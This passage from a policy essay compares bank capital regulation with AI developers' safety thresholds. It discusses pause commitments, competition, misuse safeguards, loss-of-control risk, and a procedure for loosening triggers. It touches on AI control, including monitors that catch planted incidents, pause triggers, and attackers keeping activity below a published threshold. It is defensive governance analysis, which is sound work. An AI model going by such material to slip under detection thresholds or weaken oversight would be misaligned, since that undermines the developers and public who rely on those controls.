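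Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects more strongly, arguing that even if the world were six model generations away from losing control, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Häggström also rejects waiting for rivals before accepting a longer period, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome. Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits.

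### Scarce capital and careless rivals

Kashyap and Stein's argument for a lower confidence level in recessions does not carry over well to loosening AI rules in a race. A safety requirement becomes more burdensome in both cases. In a recession, the added burden falls on society, because a worthwhile loan that one bank cannot make may never be made by anyone else, whereas in a race most of it falls on the developer that slows down.

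In the earlier payment-system example, a pause costing €2 million was worthwhile if the probability of failure exceeded 1 in 8,000. Suppose competition raises the developer's cost to €10 million because customers leave. The developer's own break-even probability rises to 1 in 1,600. If the customers switch to a rival that serves them equally well and equally safely, society has lost nothing, and the right threshold is still 1 in 8,000. If the rival is less safe, the extra harm counts against pausing.

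Looser rules can also speed up the race that prompted them. When one developer cuts its testing time, its rivals fall behind and have the same reason to cut theirs. A rule that loosens in response to competition is therefore procyclical in the banking sense. Bank regulators faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when banks from countries with lenient rules were undercutting others. They responded with the 1988 accord, which set a common minimum rather than letting each bank hold as little capital as its least-capitalized competitor.

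The collective-action defence is strongest for misuse. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 100 would-be attackers a year. If a careless rival then releases an equally capable model, and 80 of the attackers can use that instead, the safeguards prevent only 20 attacks. If the safeguards cost €30 million a year and each attack does €1 million of harm, they were worthwhile before the release but no longer are. The rival's release has reduced what the safeguards achieve, so the developer can defend the adjustment without accepting more harm.

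The same reasoning fails for loss of control. Suppose two developers each have a 1 percent yearly chance of losing control of a model, for a combined risk of 1.99 percent. If one of them cuts its own risk to 0.1 percent, the combined risk falls to 1.10 percent. That is a reduction of 0.89 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if it had no rival, so a competitor's carelessness gives a developer no reason to be careless with its own models.

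Anthropic's argument is broader because it concerns what happens to the industry when a careful developer stops. Suppose a pause would cut the developer's own risk from 1 to 0.2 percent, and its rivals' combined risk is 4 percent. The pause helps as long as the rivals' risk rises by less than 0.8 percentage points. Nobody has measured how a pause would affect that risk. It might rise by more if the rivals gained customers and talent, and if the careful developer's safety research had been protecting everyone. It might also fall if the pause persuaded governments or other companies to act.

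Amodei's own account of competition weakens the assumption that rivals would carry on regardless. He argues that companies copy each other's responsible practices, partly because job candidates ask for them, and that this effect is very strong. If he is right, rivals might copy some of a developer's restraint, but they might also copy its loosened rules. The exchange of loss figures is a small example. OpenAI published first, at some disadvantage to itself, and Anthropic published its own figures twelve days later. But publishing a chart is a far smaller sacrifice than a long pause, and one exchange between two American companies is weak evidence of how others would behave.

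A developer can therefore reasonably refuse to promise that it will pause indefinitely no matter what its rivals do. That doesn't mean it should relax the triggers on its own models when a rival behaves badly.

### A procedure for changing a threshold

The following illustrative procedure combines parts of the banking rules, Mehta's proposal and company policies. It applies more scepticism to requests to loosen a threshold than to requests to tighten one.

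The developer first names the indicators that can justify changing a threshold, such as the number of sessions, the share of planted incidents that its monitors catch, and the results of tests on its safeguards. This prevents it from deciding on a change and then looking for a reason. But any fixed list will miss something, just as the credit-to-GDP gap could not have signalled the pandemic in March 2020. The developer should therefore be free to tighten a threshold for reasons outside the list, but not to loosen it.

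A tighter threshold should take effect at once, and a looser one only after a delay. The countercyclical buffer does the opposite, because banks need time to raise capital and quick relief in a crisis. An AI developer can restrict a model within hours, and a restriction that comes too late may be useless.

Before loosening the threshold again, the developer could require 13 weeks of evidence that the incident rate is below three a week. At 95 percent confidence, this allows no more than 28 incidents. If the true rate is back to two a week, the developer has about a 70 percent chance of passing on the first attempt.

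Slow loosening means that each false alarm keeps the rules unnecessarily tight for longer. If each alarm tightens the rules for 13 weeks, a developer using the 99 percent trigger, which fires falsely about once every four years, would spend about 6 percent of its time under tighter rules for no reason. With the 95 percent trigger, it would spend about 18 percent. This is tolerable for extra monitoring but not for a full pause, so there needs to be a way to end a pause sooner, such as by proving that the alarm was false.

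A floor limits how far any series of changes can loosen the thresholds. The developer might decide, for example, that it will always pause after losing control of a model, and that it will never tolerate a severe event in more than 1 in 10,000 sessions. Someone has to choose the floor by judgment, and a company under pressure can abandon it. Anthropic's old pause commitment was such a floor, and the company removed it before the situation it feared had arisen. A legal floor would be harder to remove, but also harder to correct if it were wrong.

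People outside the team that wants the change should approve any loosening. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Both must also approve a risk report if a decision to proceed depends heavily on comparisons with rivals. Amodei would go further and give outside evaluators access similar to employees' access. He cites as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

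Outside approval takes time, but the delay matters less if only loosening needs approval, because the stricter threshold stays in force while the approvers decide. Another risk is that the approvers can become too close to the company. Mehta also warns of the opposite danger, that a government could use its power over developers for surveillance or coercion, and suggests strict limits on how officials may use the data they receive.

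The developer then publishes the old and new thresholds, the data behind the change and the name of whoever approved it. Attackers could stay just below a precise published threshold, and rivals might treat a published loosening as permission to loosen their own. The developer can hinder attackers by keeping the details of its detectors secret. Hiding the change itself would not solve the problem with rivals, who would probably hear of it anyway and might think it was larger than it was.

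Finally, every loosening expires, perhaps after six months, and the threshold returns to its stricter setting unless the developer makes the case again. Renewals can become a formality, especially once products depend on the looser setting. Mehta proposes expiry dates for the whole system of controls, so that legislators must periodically reauthorise it and a government cannot abuse it indefinitely. That protects developers from the state, but the controls could lapse through inaction. An expiry date that applies only to loosening avoids this.

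Under this procedure, a developer whose use has doubled could have its trigger raised from seven to ten by showing its session counts and an unchanged incident rate per session. A developer that cites a careless rival would need evidence that the people its safeguards block are getting the same help elsewhere. It could then relax those safeguards, down to the floor, but the rival's conduct would not affect its triggers for loss of control.
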